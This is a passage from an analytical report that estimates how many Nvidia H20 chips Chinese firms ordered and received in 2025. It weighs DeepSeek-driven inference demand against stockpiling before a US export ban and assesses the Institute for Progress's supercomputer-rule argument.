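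However, Nvidia's revenue supports it. Epoch AI estimates that H20s made up about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing between February 2024 and April 2025. That revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so the H20's share would be about $13.3 billion. At about $12,200 each, Epoch AI's average price for 2024, this comes to 1.09 million chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that China had bought 1,495,352 H20s by April 2025. Subtracting 380,000 for the final quarter leaves about 1.1 million bought earlier. This is not independent confirmation, because both calculations start from the same revenue and similar prices. The seven-digit figure is also more precise than the data allow. A reasonable estimate is that China had about 1.1 million H20s in January 2025 and 1.5 million in April, give or take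 perhaps a few hundred thousand.

### When analysts count orders as chips

Some reports stopped distinguishing orders from deliveries within a day or two of the original story. TweakTown's *Chinese companies including TikTok owner ByteDance, purchase $16B worth of NVIDIA H20* described the orders reported by The Information as a purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* stated that the three largest buyers had "accumulated" around one million H20s, but Nikkei Asia's source had said that they asked for that many and received fewer. By contrast, Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA's H20* noted that it was unclear whether Nvidia had filled all the orders.

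Counting ordered chips as delivered would change an assessment of China's training capacity. In arithmetic speed, the 1.33 million chips ordered are equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, which would have roughly matched xAI's Colossus. Colossus had 200,000 chips at the time, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The 380,000 chips delivered are equivalent to about 57,000 H100s, a little over a quarter of Colossus. An analyst who made this error would also look for data centers with more than 500 megawatts of new power for the chips alone, when the delivered chips needed about 150. Failing to find those data centers, the analyst might conclude that China was hiding them.

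Order totals can also include the same demand twice. A buyer who doubts that one server maker can deliver may place the same order with another and cancel the slower one. If ByteDance sells some of its chips to Tencent, an analyst who adds up each company's purchases will count those chips twice.

Export controls widen the gap between orders and deliveries because they can cancel a large part of the order book at once. Fortune (2023), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia faced the cancellation of more than $5 billion of planned deliveries to China after Washington tightened its rules in October 2023. Orders placed shortly before a possible ban are therefore among the least reliable guides to what a buyer will receive, and reporters are especially likely to hear about them.

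## How running DeepSeek's models created demand for chips

The H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025 would have filled more than 160,000 servers, at eight chips per server. Buyers who wanted them for commercial use needed an enormous amount of computing work to keep them in use, and DeepSeek's models could create that work in several steps.

Because V3 and R1 were free to download, many companies could host them, and each host needed chips. R1 also wrote out its reasoning, so each question took more computation to answer. If an ordinary model answers in 300 tokens and a reasoning model writes 3,000, the reasoning model needs roughly ten times as much computation. The number of generative AI users in China also rose 107 percent between December 2024 and June 2025, to 515 million, according to TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025).

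Demand for chips can also grow faster than the number of tokens, because every company that hosts a model needs a minimum number of chips. For each copy of R1 it runs, Ant Group uses 32 H20s, with two servers to read prompts and two to write answers. At full load, such a copy can write almost a billion tokens a day. A company with a tenth of that traffic would still have to buy 32 chips for the same setup.

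A small buyer could use a single server with eight H20s instead, but would get much less output from each chip. The best result in *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a test of DeepSeek-V3.1 on one such server, was 865 answer tokens a second, or 108 per chip. That is less than a sixth of Ant Group's 714. A hospital's server would also be idle for much of the night.

### What Reuters' sources reported

Six sources told Reuters in February 2025 that demand for DeepSeek's models had caused a jump in H20 orders from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and from smaller health care and education firms. The three large companies did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Nvidia would not discuss Chinese demand and said only that its products won on merit.

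The six sources' agreement is reasonably good evidence that orders rose, but weaker evidence of why. Reuters identified the employer of only one, the source who described smaller buyers and worked for a server maker. A server seller sees the orders and hears the customer's explanation, but may not know what the customer will run on the chips a year later. Buyers also had good reason to cite DeepSeek rather than a possible ban, since talking openly about stockpiling might have encouraged Washington to act sooner.

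Reuters also quoted Nori Chiou of White Oak Capital Partners, an investment firm in Singapore, who argued that better models get more use and so need more computing power for inference. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Nolan that DeepSeek would have no immediate effect on Nvidia because demand for its chips already exceeded supply. If Nguyen was right, Chinese companies wanted more chips even before R1 came out, and DeepSeek's success added to the shortage.

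A month later, signs of a shortage appeared in China itself. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice in which H3C, one of the country's largest server makers, told clients that H20 stocks were nearly gone and that new shipments would not arrive until mid-April. According to the notice, H3C would give priority to long-term customers with more profitable orders. After the article appeared, H3C denied issuing the notice. But a distributor also told Reuters that when it tried to buy H20s it had been promised, the seller had already sold them at higher prices.

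A surge in the use of AI models would exhaust the supply of H20 chips, but so would stockpiling. The notice attributed the uncertain supply to geopolitical tension. To estimate how much of the shortage came from running models, we need to know how many tokens Chinese companies were processing and how many chips that required.

### Converting tokens into chips

The calculation is simple:

**chips = tokens a day ÷ (tokens a second per chip × 86,400 × utilization)**

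There are 86,400 seconds in a day. Utilization here is the chip's average load, as a share of the speed it reaches when fully busy. If users request 10 trillion tokens a day, each chip can process 1,000 a second and the average load is half, the result is:

10 trillion ÷ (1,000 × 86,400 × 0.5) ≈ 231,000 chips

If the average load were only a quarter, the same traffic would take 463,000 chips.

Token totals for real services are harder to convert into numbers of chips because the published figures usually combine tokens that need very different amounts of computation. An H20 at Ant Group processes about 2,060 prompt tokens a second but generates 714. Some prompt tokens need almost no computation because the service has saved the results from an earlier request that began with the same text.

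Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the token counts DeepSeek published for one day, February 27 to 28, 2025. V3 and R1 took in 608 billion prompt tokens and generated 168 billion answer tokens. The service had stored results for 342 billion of the prompt tokens, so it had to process only the other 266 billion. Of the 776 billion total tokens, 22 percent were answers, 34 percent were new prompt text, and 44 percent were prompt text with stored results, which needed almost no computation.

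DeepSeek handled all this traffic with about 1,800 H800 chips on average, surprisingly few for an app that was then famous around the world. It used an average of 227 servers with eight chips each, and 278 servers at the busiest time. At Ant Group's speeds and half load, the same traffic would need about 8,400 H20s.

### Token volumes in early 2025

ByteDance, whose Doubao is China's most-used AI app, published the largest figures. Its models processed 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion in September, according to Fortune. *火山引擎攻势凶猛,用AI把云重做一遍*, a Chinese article on ByteDance's cloud business, gives a figure of 16.4 trillion a day for May.

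ByteDance did not say how many of these tokens were prompts. If it had the same mix as DeepSeek and its models ran at Ant Group's speeds, the March volume would convert as follows:

- Answers: 2.75 trillion ÷ (714 × 86,400 × 0.5) ≈ 89,000 chips
- New prompt text: 4.35 trillion ÷ (2,060 × 86,400 × 0.5) ≈ 49,000 chips

The total is about 138,000 H20s. Treating all 12.7 trillion tokens as answers gives an upper limit of 412,000, which is far too high for a normal service.

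National figures are less consistent. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said daily use had passed 30 trillion tokens by the end of June 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). In April 2026, officials said daily use had risen from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). The starting figure is hard to believe, since ByteDance alone reported 12.7 trillion a day by March. But that starting figure is close to the 952 billion a day that the Chinese article gives for public clouds in December 2024, so officials may have initially left out the AI companies' own apps and later included them. If so, use grew much less than a hundredfold over the year.

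The market research firm IDC counts only tokens from models that customers use through public clouds. It found 536.7 trillion in the first half of 2025, or about 3 trillion a day, and gave ByteDance 49 percent of the market, according to Yicai Global (2025). ByteDance's share was therefore about 1.5 trillion a day, roughly a ninth of its own March figure. Most of ByteDance's remaining tokens probably came from Doubao and the company's other apps.

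The gap was similar for the full year. Cheng's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* cites an IDC count of 1.944 quadrillion tokens for business customers in 2025. That is about 9 percent of the national total of 21.1 quadrillion in CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026), so looking only at cloud sales would miss most of the inference in China.

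The table converts these volumes into H20s at half load.

| Service | Tokens a day (trillion) | H20s needed with DeepSeek's mix | H20s needed if all tokens were answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service, late February 2025 | 0.78 | 8,400 | Not applicable |
| Public clouds in China, first half of 2025 | 3.0 | 32,000 | 96,000 |
| ByteDance, March 2025 | 12.7 | 138,000 | 412,000 |
| ByteDance, May 2025 | 16.4 | 178,000 | 532,000 |
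| All of China, end of June 2025 | 30 | 326,000 | 973,000 |
| All of China, end of 2025 | 100 | 1.1 million | 3.2 million |

The first column of chip counts is probably too low for early 2025. Ant Group published its speeds in September, after months of work on the software, and Zhang and colleagues believed they were the fastest anyone had achieved on the H20. If companies got only half that speed in the spring, they needed twice as many chips. Each chip also produces fewer tokens when a provider promises its users faster responses. In Ant Group's fastest service, each chip handles 12 requests at a time instead of 48 and generates 423 tokens a second, so the same number of answers takes 69 percent more chips. ByteDance's Doubao models may need more or less computing per token than DeepSeek's.

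### How much of the orders this use explains

Assuming DeepSeek's mix, ByteDance's entire March volume would have needed about a tenth of the roughly 1.33 million H20s ordered. All of China's volume at the end of June would have needed about a quarter of them, or about half if the software ran half as fast as Ant Group's.

Even these shares overstate how much of the orders commercial demand explains, because they assume that the buyers had no chips to begin with. China already had about 1.1 million H20s in January. At half load on DeepSeek's mix, they could have processed about 100 trillion tokens a day, eight times ByteDance's March volume. Many of those chips were surely doing other work or belonged to companies with little traffic, but China as a whole had enough H20s for the inference it was doing.

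DeepSeek's models accounted for an even smaller part of the demand. If Chinese clouds and apps together had served ten times as many DeepSeek tokens as DeepSeek did itself, they would have needed about 84,000 H20s, or 6 percent of the orders. ByteDance's much larger token volume came from its own Doubao models. DeepSeek may have pushed ByteDance to expand faster, but that is different from companies needing chips to host R1.

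Reasoning also added less to the computing load than the spread of R1 might suggest. ByteDance's cloud unit found that its business customers used "deep thinking" in only 18 percent of cases because it was slow and expensive (datayuan, 2025, *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*). In October 2025, ByteDance introduced a shorter thinking mode that cut output tokens by 77.5 percent without making the results worse.

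However, companies also buy chips for the traffic they expect later. An H20 ordered in February might go into service in the summer and run for years. Between March and September, ByteDance's volume grew by more than 17 trillion tokens a day. Handling that growth would take about 188,000 additional H20s if the mix of input and output tokens matched DeepSeek's, and up to 561,000 if every token were output. The 380,000 or so chips that Nvidia delivered to all Chinese buyers before the April cutoff fall within that range. A buyer who foresaw in March that China would reach 100 trillion tokens a day by December could have justified most of the 1.33 million chips on commercial grounds.

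Later growth is a poor guide to what buyers expected, though, because the mix of uses changed. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reports that Doubao passed that mark in March 2026 and that ByteDance attributed the recent growth mainly to video creation and AI agents. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, also names video as the main driver. By June, Doubao had reached 180 trillion tokens a day, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). Few buyers could have planned for this in early 2025, and the speed at which an H20 generates text with R1 is little help in estimating how many chips a video service needs.

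Inference already under way in the first half of 2025 thus explains between a tenth and a half of the orders, and probably less, given the chips already in China. The rest could be commercial demand only if buyers were confident of very fast growth.

### H20s that companies used for inference

There is direct evidence that large companies ran models on H20s. Zhang and colleagues report that Ant Group, where their team handles all inference, has H20 clusters "at very large scale" because the chips were easy to get. In August 2026, engineers were still adapting new models to the H20. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how to run a later DeepSeek model on a version of the chip with 141 GB of memory. Handling one request at a time, an H20 server generated 271 tokens a second, compared with 384 on the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip. Engineers would have little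 reason to do this work if the H20s had gone only into training clusters or warehouses.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba that describes a system for sharing chips among many models. Alibaba had been using 1,192 H20s to offer 47 models to cloud customers. With this system, it needed only 213, or 82 percent fewer.

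Alibaba could save so much because customers hardly used most of these models. Each received an average of one request every 27 seconds, so all 47 together received fewer than two a second. But a model has to be in a chip's memory before it can answer, and loading it takes time, so Alibaba had reserved chips for each model, which sat idle between requests.

The obvious remedy is to let several models share a chip and load each one when a request arrives. This helps less than one might expect, because a request takes about 17 seconds to complete. Xiang and colleagues calculate the average number of models that are busy at any moment as:

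**busy models = number of models × (1 − e^(−requests per second for each model × seconds per request))**

Of 100 models with the traffic above, about 47 are busy at once, even though only 3.7 requests arrive each second in total. If a chip has to finish one model's request before starting another's, the provider still needs about 47 chips, or about one for every two models.

Aegaeon instead switches models in the middle of an answer. It writes some tokens for one user, moves that request's cache to the server's main memory, then loads another model and writes some tokens for someone else. The first user does not notice if the chip returns before the text already written runs out. Alibaba's targets allow ten seconds for the first token and a tenth of a second for each later one. Switching used to take too long for this to work, but Xiang and colleagues cut the delay by up to 97 percent, to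 less than a second. In their tests, one chip could serve up to seven models.

The paper confirms that Alibaba used H20s for inference, but it covers only 1,192 chips, about a thousandth of the H20s in China at the time. Those chips ran small and medium-sized models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, not the much larger V3 and R1.

Xiang and colleagues' finding about waste applies more widely. Alibaba had reserved 17.7 percent of a fleet of about 30,000 chips, or about 5,300 chips, for models that received only 1.35 percent of requests. If Aegaeon could reduce that number by 82 percent too, Alibaba would free about 4,400 chips, or 15 percent of the fleet. Alibaba could not expect to save 82 percent across the whole fleet, because the chips running popular models are already much busier.

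Even after the change, the average chip was busy only 48 percent of the time, up from between 13 and 34 percent. Alibaba keeps spare chips for traffic peaks and breakdowns. The table's assumption of half load is about right for a well-run service, but a wasteful one could need two or three times as many chips. Some of the H20 orders may therefore have made up for inefficient use of chips. Better software could have met part of the demand without new chips, and Alibaba had a strong incentive to write it once chips became scarce.

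### What Tencent said about its spending

Tencent had begun buying more chips before DeepSeek became famous. Its capital spending in the last quarter of 2024 rose 386 percent from a year earlier, to 36.6 billion yuan (about $5 billion), largely because it bought more chips for inference, according to Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI*. That quarter accounted for almost half of its capital spending for the year. DeepSeek released R1 after the quarter ended, so R1 cannot have caused the increase and at most gave Tencent a reason to continue buying.

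Tencent planned to spend still more in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in March that its capital spending would be a low-teens percentage of revenue, or more than $10 billion. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, praised DeepSeek's efficiency, and the company decided to use DeepSeek's model alongside its own, Hunyuan. A more efficient model needs fewer chips for each answer, so Tencent must have expected the number of answers to grow faster than efficiency, or also wanted the chips for something else.

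Tencent told investors it had increased its AI investments to meet internal needs, train foundation models and support "surging demand for inference" from users, according to The Manila Times' *Achieved High Quality Revenue Growth with Sustained Operating Leverage* (2025). It did not say how much it spent on each. The statement is better evidence than an anonymous source, because a listed company can get into trouble for misleading its shareholders. But it supports the training explanation as well as the inference one, and a company has an interest in presenting its spending as a response to paying customers.

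### How idle data centers and a shortage can coexist

Some of China's AI data centers stood unused while companies were ordering more chips. Shilov (2025) mentions this in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* as one reason the surge was surprising, but gives no figures. The idle data centers seem to suggest that buyers did not need another million chips for inference.

But companies cannot always use idle computing power. The servers in an idle data center may have too little memory for R1. The chips may be in the wrong place, have poor network connections or need software that the customer does not use. A local owner who built a data center for training may have no experience running a service that must answer millions of people within seconds.

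Demand also varies over the day. Suppose a chatbot needs 100 chips in the evening, 20 at night and 50 on average. Its owner has to buy 100, so on average half of them will be idle. Yet the service will still run short of chips if evening traffic grows by a tenth. DeepSeek moves servers to research and training at night, but a hospital with a single server has no second use for it.

Alibaba had thousands of chips sitting nearly idle, reserved for unpopular models, while bursts of traffic overloaded the chips it had reserved for popular ones such as DeepSeek's and its own Qwen. Until it could move capacity quickly from one model to another, buying more H20s was the easy way to shorten the queue for the popular models.

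## Buying ahead of an expected ban

The AI services that Chinese companies were already running in early 2025 needed at most about half of the H20s they ordered. Fear of a ban could explain much of the rest, even if the buyers' use of chips did not change. A company that normally buys 30,000 chips a quarter may order 120,000 in January if it thinks it can't buy any in May. Its orders quadruple, but it starts using the chips at the same pace as before. If the ban never comes, it orders almost nothing for the rest of the year.

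### When it pays to buy early

A chip bought early costs money to hold until the company needs it, while a chip bought later may never arrive. Buying early is cheaper when:

**chance of a ban × cost of going without the chip > cost of holding it until needed**

The cost of holding a chip includes storage, interest on the purchase price and the value the chip loses as newer ones appear. The cost of going without one is what the company loses by using the next best option, such as a Huawei chip, or by turning customers away.

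Suppose an H20 costs $12,000, holding one costs 2 percent of that a month, or $240, and going without one would cost a company $6,000. The company thinks a ban would come soon and last. If it puts the chance of a ban at 50 percent, waiting to buy costs it $3,000 per chip on average, the same as holding a chip for 12.5 months. The company should therefore buy all the chips it will need over the next 12.5 months now and leave the rest for later. The table shows the result for a company that needs 10,000 chips a month and decides once, at the start of a quarter.

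| Chance of a ban | Average loss from waiting, per chip | Months of needs worth buying now | Chips ordered that quarter | Compared with a normal quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $600 | 2.5 | 30,000 | 1.0 times |
| 25% | $1,500 | 6.25 | 62,500 | 2.1 times |
| 50% | $3,000 | 12.5 | 125,000 | 4.2 times |
| 80% | $4,800 | 20 | 200,000 | 6.7 times |

The costs are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. A small risk of a ban has no effect on the quarter's orders, while a moderate risk can double them. Doubling the cost of going without chips also doubles the number of months of supply worth buying, so a company with a profitable AI service should buy further ahead than one that is still experimenting. Large cloud companies can hold chips cheaply because they can rent them out until they need them for their own services.

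Grocery distributors also buy ahead when a manufacturer offers a temporary discount. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a 1997 article by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, cites an estimate that distributors made 80 percent of their purchases from manufacturers before they needed the goods. Once the price returned to normal, they stopped ordering until they had used up their stock.

### A year's purchases in one quarter

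Nvidia's revenue from China was $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, an average of about $4.3 billion a quarter. The $16 billion of H20 orders reported for the first three months of 2025 was 3.7 times that average, or about eleven months of purchases. Buyers could have produced this jump by placing most of a year's orders in one quarter, without increasing the total number of chips they wanted.

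The size of the jump depends on the baseline. The $17.1 billion counts sales by billing address, and many customers use Singapore for invoicing. Nvidia later recalculated its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and its *Segment Information* gives the new figure for China, including Hong Kong, as $25.0 billion in the same year. Both figures include other products, such as gaming cards. The H20 alone probably brought in about $13.3 billion.

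| Baseline, year to January 2025 | Revenue ($ billion) | Average quarter ($ billion) | $16 billion compared with an average quarter | Months of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products, by billing address | 17.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 times | 11 |
| All products, by headquarters | 25.0 | 6.3 | 2.6 times | 8 |
| H20 only (estimate) | 13.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 times | 14 |

The estimate for the H20 alone is the closest match to the orders, but it is also the least certain. The headquarters figure probably includes chips that Chinese companies bought for data centers abroad, where they could use better chips than the H20.

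Shilov also compared the orders with Nvidia's China revenue in early 2024, which he put at $2.4 billion to $2.5 billion, and found an increase of more than six times. This comparison makes the jump look larger than it was, because Nvidia had only just begun shipping H20s then.

Chinese companies' purchases were also growing before the surge. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China doubled in a year, from $12.3 billion to $25.0 billion. If that growth had continued, revenue in the first quarter of 2025 would have been about $9 billion, and the $16 billion in orders would be less than twice that. But all of these comparisons are between orders and revenue, and orders can include chips for delivery many months later. The right baseline would be the value of H20 orders in an ordinary quarter, which nobody has published.

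### Ordering more than the company wants

Buyers who expect a shortage may also exaggerate their orders. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) describes this as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders fluctuate more than sales and the swings grow at each step from the shop back to the factory. Procter & Gamble noticed the effect with diapers. Babies used them at a steady rate, but distributors' orders rose and fell sharply.

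In the paper's model of a shortage, several buyers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer can produce. If they order more than it produces, each receives a share in proportion to its order:

**chips received = own order × output ÷ total orders**

Suppose two companies each want 100,000 chips, but the manufacturer can make only 100,000 in total. If both order what they want, each gets 50,000. If one orders 200,000, it gets about 67,000 and its rival gets 33,000, so the rival has reason to double its order too. Each then gets 50,000 again, but the manufacturer sees orders for 400,000 chips when its customers want only 200,000.

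Buyers' main reason to limit their orders is that output may turn out higher than expected, leaving them with chips they do not want. If they can cancel for free, they have little reason to hold back. Lee and colleagues describe how orders surged when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. When supply recovered, many resellers canceled, and the company lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unnecessary capacity.

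The evidence was mostly anecdotal until *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) studied 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain that shared a warehouse. When the warehouse's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, the chance that a store ordered the product on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 percent. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, so a store could gain by ordering before the others, as depositors do by withdrawing early in a bank run, but not by exaggerating its order. The paper therefore distinguishes hoarding, where a store orders early but wants everything it orders, from deceit, where it orders two weeks' supply hoping to receive one.

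Hoarding fits what is known about the H20 orders. Buyers had reason to expect a shortage, and new chips took many months to make. They also had much more to lose by waiting than supermarket shoppers do, because an export ban may last for years, while a supermarket can usually restock within days or weeks.

There is much less evidence of deceit. Buyers could have placed the same order with several server makers, since Reuters names H3C, Inspur, Lenovo and xFusion as major Nvidia partners in China, but no public report shows that they did. There is also no evidence of the wave of cancellations that usually reveals exaggerated orders, but cancellations normally come once supply recovers, and Washington stopped H20 sales before that could happen. Chinese companies did face pressure to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, in September 2025, but that pressure came from China's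 internet regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

Buyers may have exaggerated their H20 orders even though Nvidia spent billions of dollars preparing to fill them. Hewlett-Packard also took its resellers' orders seriously when those orders were exaggerated.

### Evidence that buyers expected a ban

Chinese companies had known for months that Washington might restrict the H20. In November 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) warned that talk of regulating the chip might lead to more stockpiling. At the end of January 2025, Bloomberg reported that the new administration was considering such limits, although the talks were at a very early stage (*Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales*). Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that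 high-level officials had discussed the idea for more than half a year (*Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia's China sales, sources say*). In late February, Fortune (2025) reported that some officials still wanted to restrict more of Nvidia's chips.

Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that people in the chip industry had widely expected limits on the H20 by April, but that the administration had dropped the plan. The article appeared on April 9, the same day that Washington told Nvidia it needed a license. If the outcome was that hard to predict even that day, buyers in January could reasonably have put the chance of a ban anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. In the example above, that range gives anything from a modest rise in orders to a more than sixfold one.

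These reports show that buyers had a reason to hurry, but not that they acted on it. The best-known evidence of motive comes from The Information, which wrote that companies placed the $16 billion of orders "ahead of a potential U.S. ban". That phrase may describe only the timing of the orders. MT Newswires, summarizing the article the same day, presented it as a motive, writing that the companies were trying to get ahead of a ban. The Information's sources may well have given that reason, but it isn't clear from the original wording.

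Shilov also thought the buyers were probably trying to beat a deadline, but he named the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, due to take effect in May. That explanation is weaker because the Biden administration's rules still allowed H20 sales to China, as Reuters noted in January. A buyer worried about the H20 had more reason to watch the new administration's plans.

The notice attributed to H3C in March is better evidence of a shortage than of fear of a ban. It listed geopolitical tension, changes in raw-material policy, shipping disruptions and production problems as risks to supply after April 20, but not a planned US ban. H3C denied issuing the notice, but the distributor who spoke to Reuters also described H20s as scarce, so the shortage was probably real.

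If the notice was genuine, H3C planned to supply its most profitable long-term customers first rather than divide the chips in proportion to order size. A customer would therefore have gained little by exaggerating its order and more by offering a higher price. But a warning that stocks were nearly gone would still have encouraged customers to order early, whatever had caused the shortage.

### Earlier stockpiling

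Chinese companies had rushed to buy chips before. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for chips due in 2024, according to Malay Mail (2023). The subheading of the Financial Times' *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (2023) linked the rush to concern that Washington would soon restrict exports, which it did two months later.

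Nvidia offered a more ordinary explanation, telling Yicai in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data center equipment and often order many months in advance. The 2023 orders also came during a worldwide rush to build generative AI, so, as with the H20 orders, it is unclear how much of the buying was due to fear of a ban and how much to demand.

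The October 2023 rules reportedly put at risk chips that Chinese companies had already ordered, so buyers probably learned that ordering early was not enough if the chips arrived late. In 2025, the three largest buyers reportedly wanted their H20s by the end of May. Companies that feared a ban would want fast delivery, but so would companies that were short of chips for DeepSeek's models.

In August 2024, Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside an AI chip's processor, because they expected new US limits (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). Huawei, Baidu and several startups bought it from Samsung, three sources told Reuters. They had increased their purchases early in the year, and China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024 (Qatar Tribune, 2024).

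These memory purchases are a more direct precedent for buying ahead of a ban than the 2023 orders, because the sources themselves linked the memory purchases to expected controls. But growing production of Chinese AI chips would also have required more memory, and the 30 percent figure does not show how much of the memory the buyers stored.

### How DeepSeek and the threat of a ban worked together

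Reuters' sources cited DeepSeek as a reason for the orders, while The Information pointed to a possible ban. Both can be right, because a company can need more chips for new uses and also buy them earlier because it expects a ban.

Suppose the company in the earlier example expects DeepSeek's models to raise its needs from 10,000 to 15,000 chips a month. The table shows its orders for the quarter with and without a 50 percent chance of a ban.

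| | No threat of a ban | 50 percent chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Without DeepSeek's models | 30,000 | 125,000 |
| With DeepSeek's models | 45,000 | 187,500 |

DeepSeek alone would add 15,000 chips to the quarter's orders, and the threat of a ban alone would add 95,000. Together they would add 157,500, because the company would also buy ahead for the new needs DeepSeek creates. The extra 47,500 chips depend on both causes, so they can't be assigned to only one. An employee on the company's AI service could therefore attribute the orders to DeepSeek's models while a colleague in purchasing attributes them to the expected ban, and both would be telling the truth.

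The two causes were also connected, because the release of R1 gave Chinese companies a new use for the H20 and gave Washington another reason to ban it. Heim told Reuters that DeepSeek's success "highlights" the issue of restricting the chip. R1 also made a shortage more damaging, since a company without enough chips could lose customers to rivals offering the same free models. Orders would be expected to rise soon after R1's release under either explanation, so the timing alone cannot distinguish between them.

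Orders can also rise faster than use when there is no threat of a ban. A buyer that sees a jump in demand replaces what it has used and also orders more for the higher demand it now expects. Lee and colleagues prove that this makes orders more variable than sales, and that longer delivery times increase the difference. If half of any unusual rise in sales carries over to the next month and delivery takes three months, the variance of orders is 2.8 times that of sales under their formula. Chips are not used up the way consumer goods are, so the number does not apply directly to the H20. But a company whose traffic was growing quickly in February would still have ordered enough chips for the traffic it expected months later.

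Buying ahead is the simplest explanation for so many orders arriving in one quarter, since they far exceeded what existing services needed. But it does not show what the companies planned to do with the chips. A company preparing a large training run would have had even more reason to hurry than one running a chatbot. With half the chips it wanted, a company could still serve about half its chatbot's users, but a training run would take twice as long, and the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

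## The case that the chips were for large training clusters

In April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published a detailed case that Chinese companies would put their H20s into very large clusters. IFP wanted the US government to stop the shipments, so it argued that the shipments would break an existing rule against exporting chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". Shortly afterward, Nvidia disclosed that the government had given a similar reason for requiring a license to export H20s.

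The rule is one of the controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2022. Whether it applies depends on what the buyer does with a chip, so exporting an H20 can be illegal even though the chip is under the performance thresholds.

### IFP's argument step by step

IFP's reasoning can be set out in seven steps:

1. The rule covers the H20. Its list includes chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, and the H20 performs 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers.
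2. The buyers are in China, one of the countries to which the rule applies.
3. A system counts as a supercomputer if it can perform at least 200 petaflops on single-precision (32-bit) numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second.
4. An H20 performs 74 trillion of these operations a second, so 2,703 chips reach the limit.
5. That many chips fit easily into 41,600 cubic feet.
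6. The reported $16 billion would buy about 1.33 million H20s. To keep every cluster under the limit, the buyers would have to divide them among at least 494 clusters.
7. Companies rarely build many small clusters when they can build larger ones, so at least one cluster would probably break the rule.

Under US export rules, a seller has "knowledge" of a violation if it is aware of a high probability of one, so IFP did not need to prove that a violation would happen. IFP argued that such a large order was a red flag that Nvidia had a duty to investigate before shipping.

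### How many H20s make a supercomputer

The figure of 2,703 chips depends on how the H20 handles 32-bit numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it reaches 44 TFLOPS. It reaches 74 TFLOPS in TF32, an Nvidia format that rounds the numbers before multiplying them. IFP used the TF32 speed, but the definition refers only to single-precision numbers and does not mention TF32. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is higher:

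200,000 TFLOPS ÷ 44 TFLOPS per chip ≈ 4,545 chips

The buyers would then need 294 clusters instead of 494 to stay under the limit. This hardly weakens IFP's argument, since almost 300 clusters would still be an odd way to use the chips.

The space requirement is also easy to meet. In IFP's floor plan, each rack holds 32 chips, and 2,703 chips take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. At the same density, 4,545 chips would take up about 25,700 cubic feet.

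But the definition limits computing power within a given volume, not the size of a whole data center. Read literally, it might allow a company to connect many more chips if it left enough empty floor between the racks. The racks would need about 2.7 times as much space as in IFP's plan, or 1.6 times as much if the limit is based on ordinary 32-bit speed. IFP acknowledges the definition does not specify how much floor space to include.

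IFP drew on American practice for its claim that companies prefer large clusters, but China's data centers may be more fragmented. Somala's *Ban the H20* cites An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many of the country's claimed "10,000-GPU clusters" were collections of unconnected chips in different places. Some H20s also went to hospitals and small firms that needed only one server.

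Even so, a cluster of 2,703 chips would use only 0.2 percent of the order. Three of China's largest technology companies would probably build at least one cluster of that size, so IFP was probably right that the order would lead to a violation. But because the limit is so low, a violation would be weak evidence of how the companies would use the other 99.8 percent.

### A supercomputer that serves users

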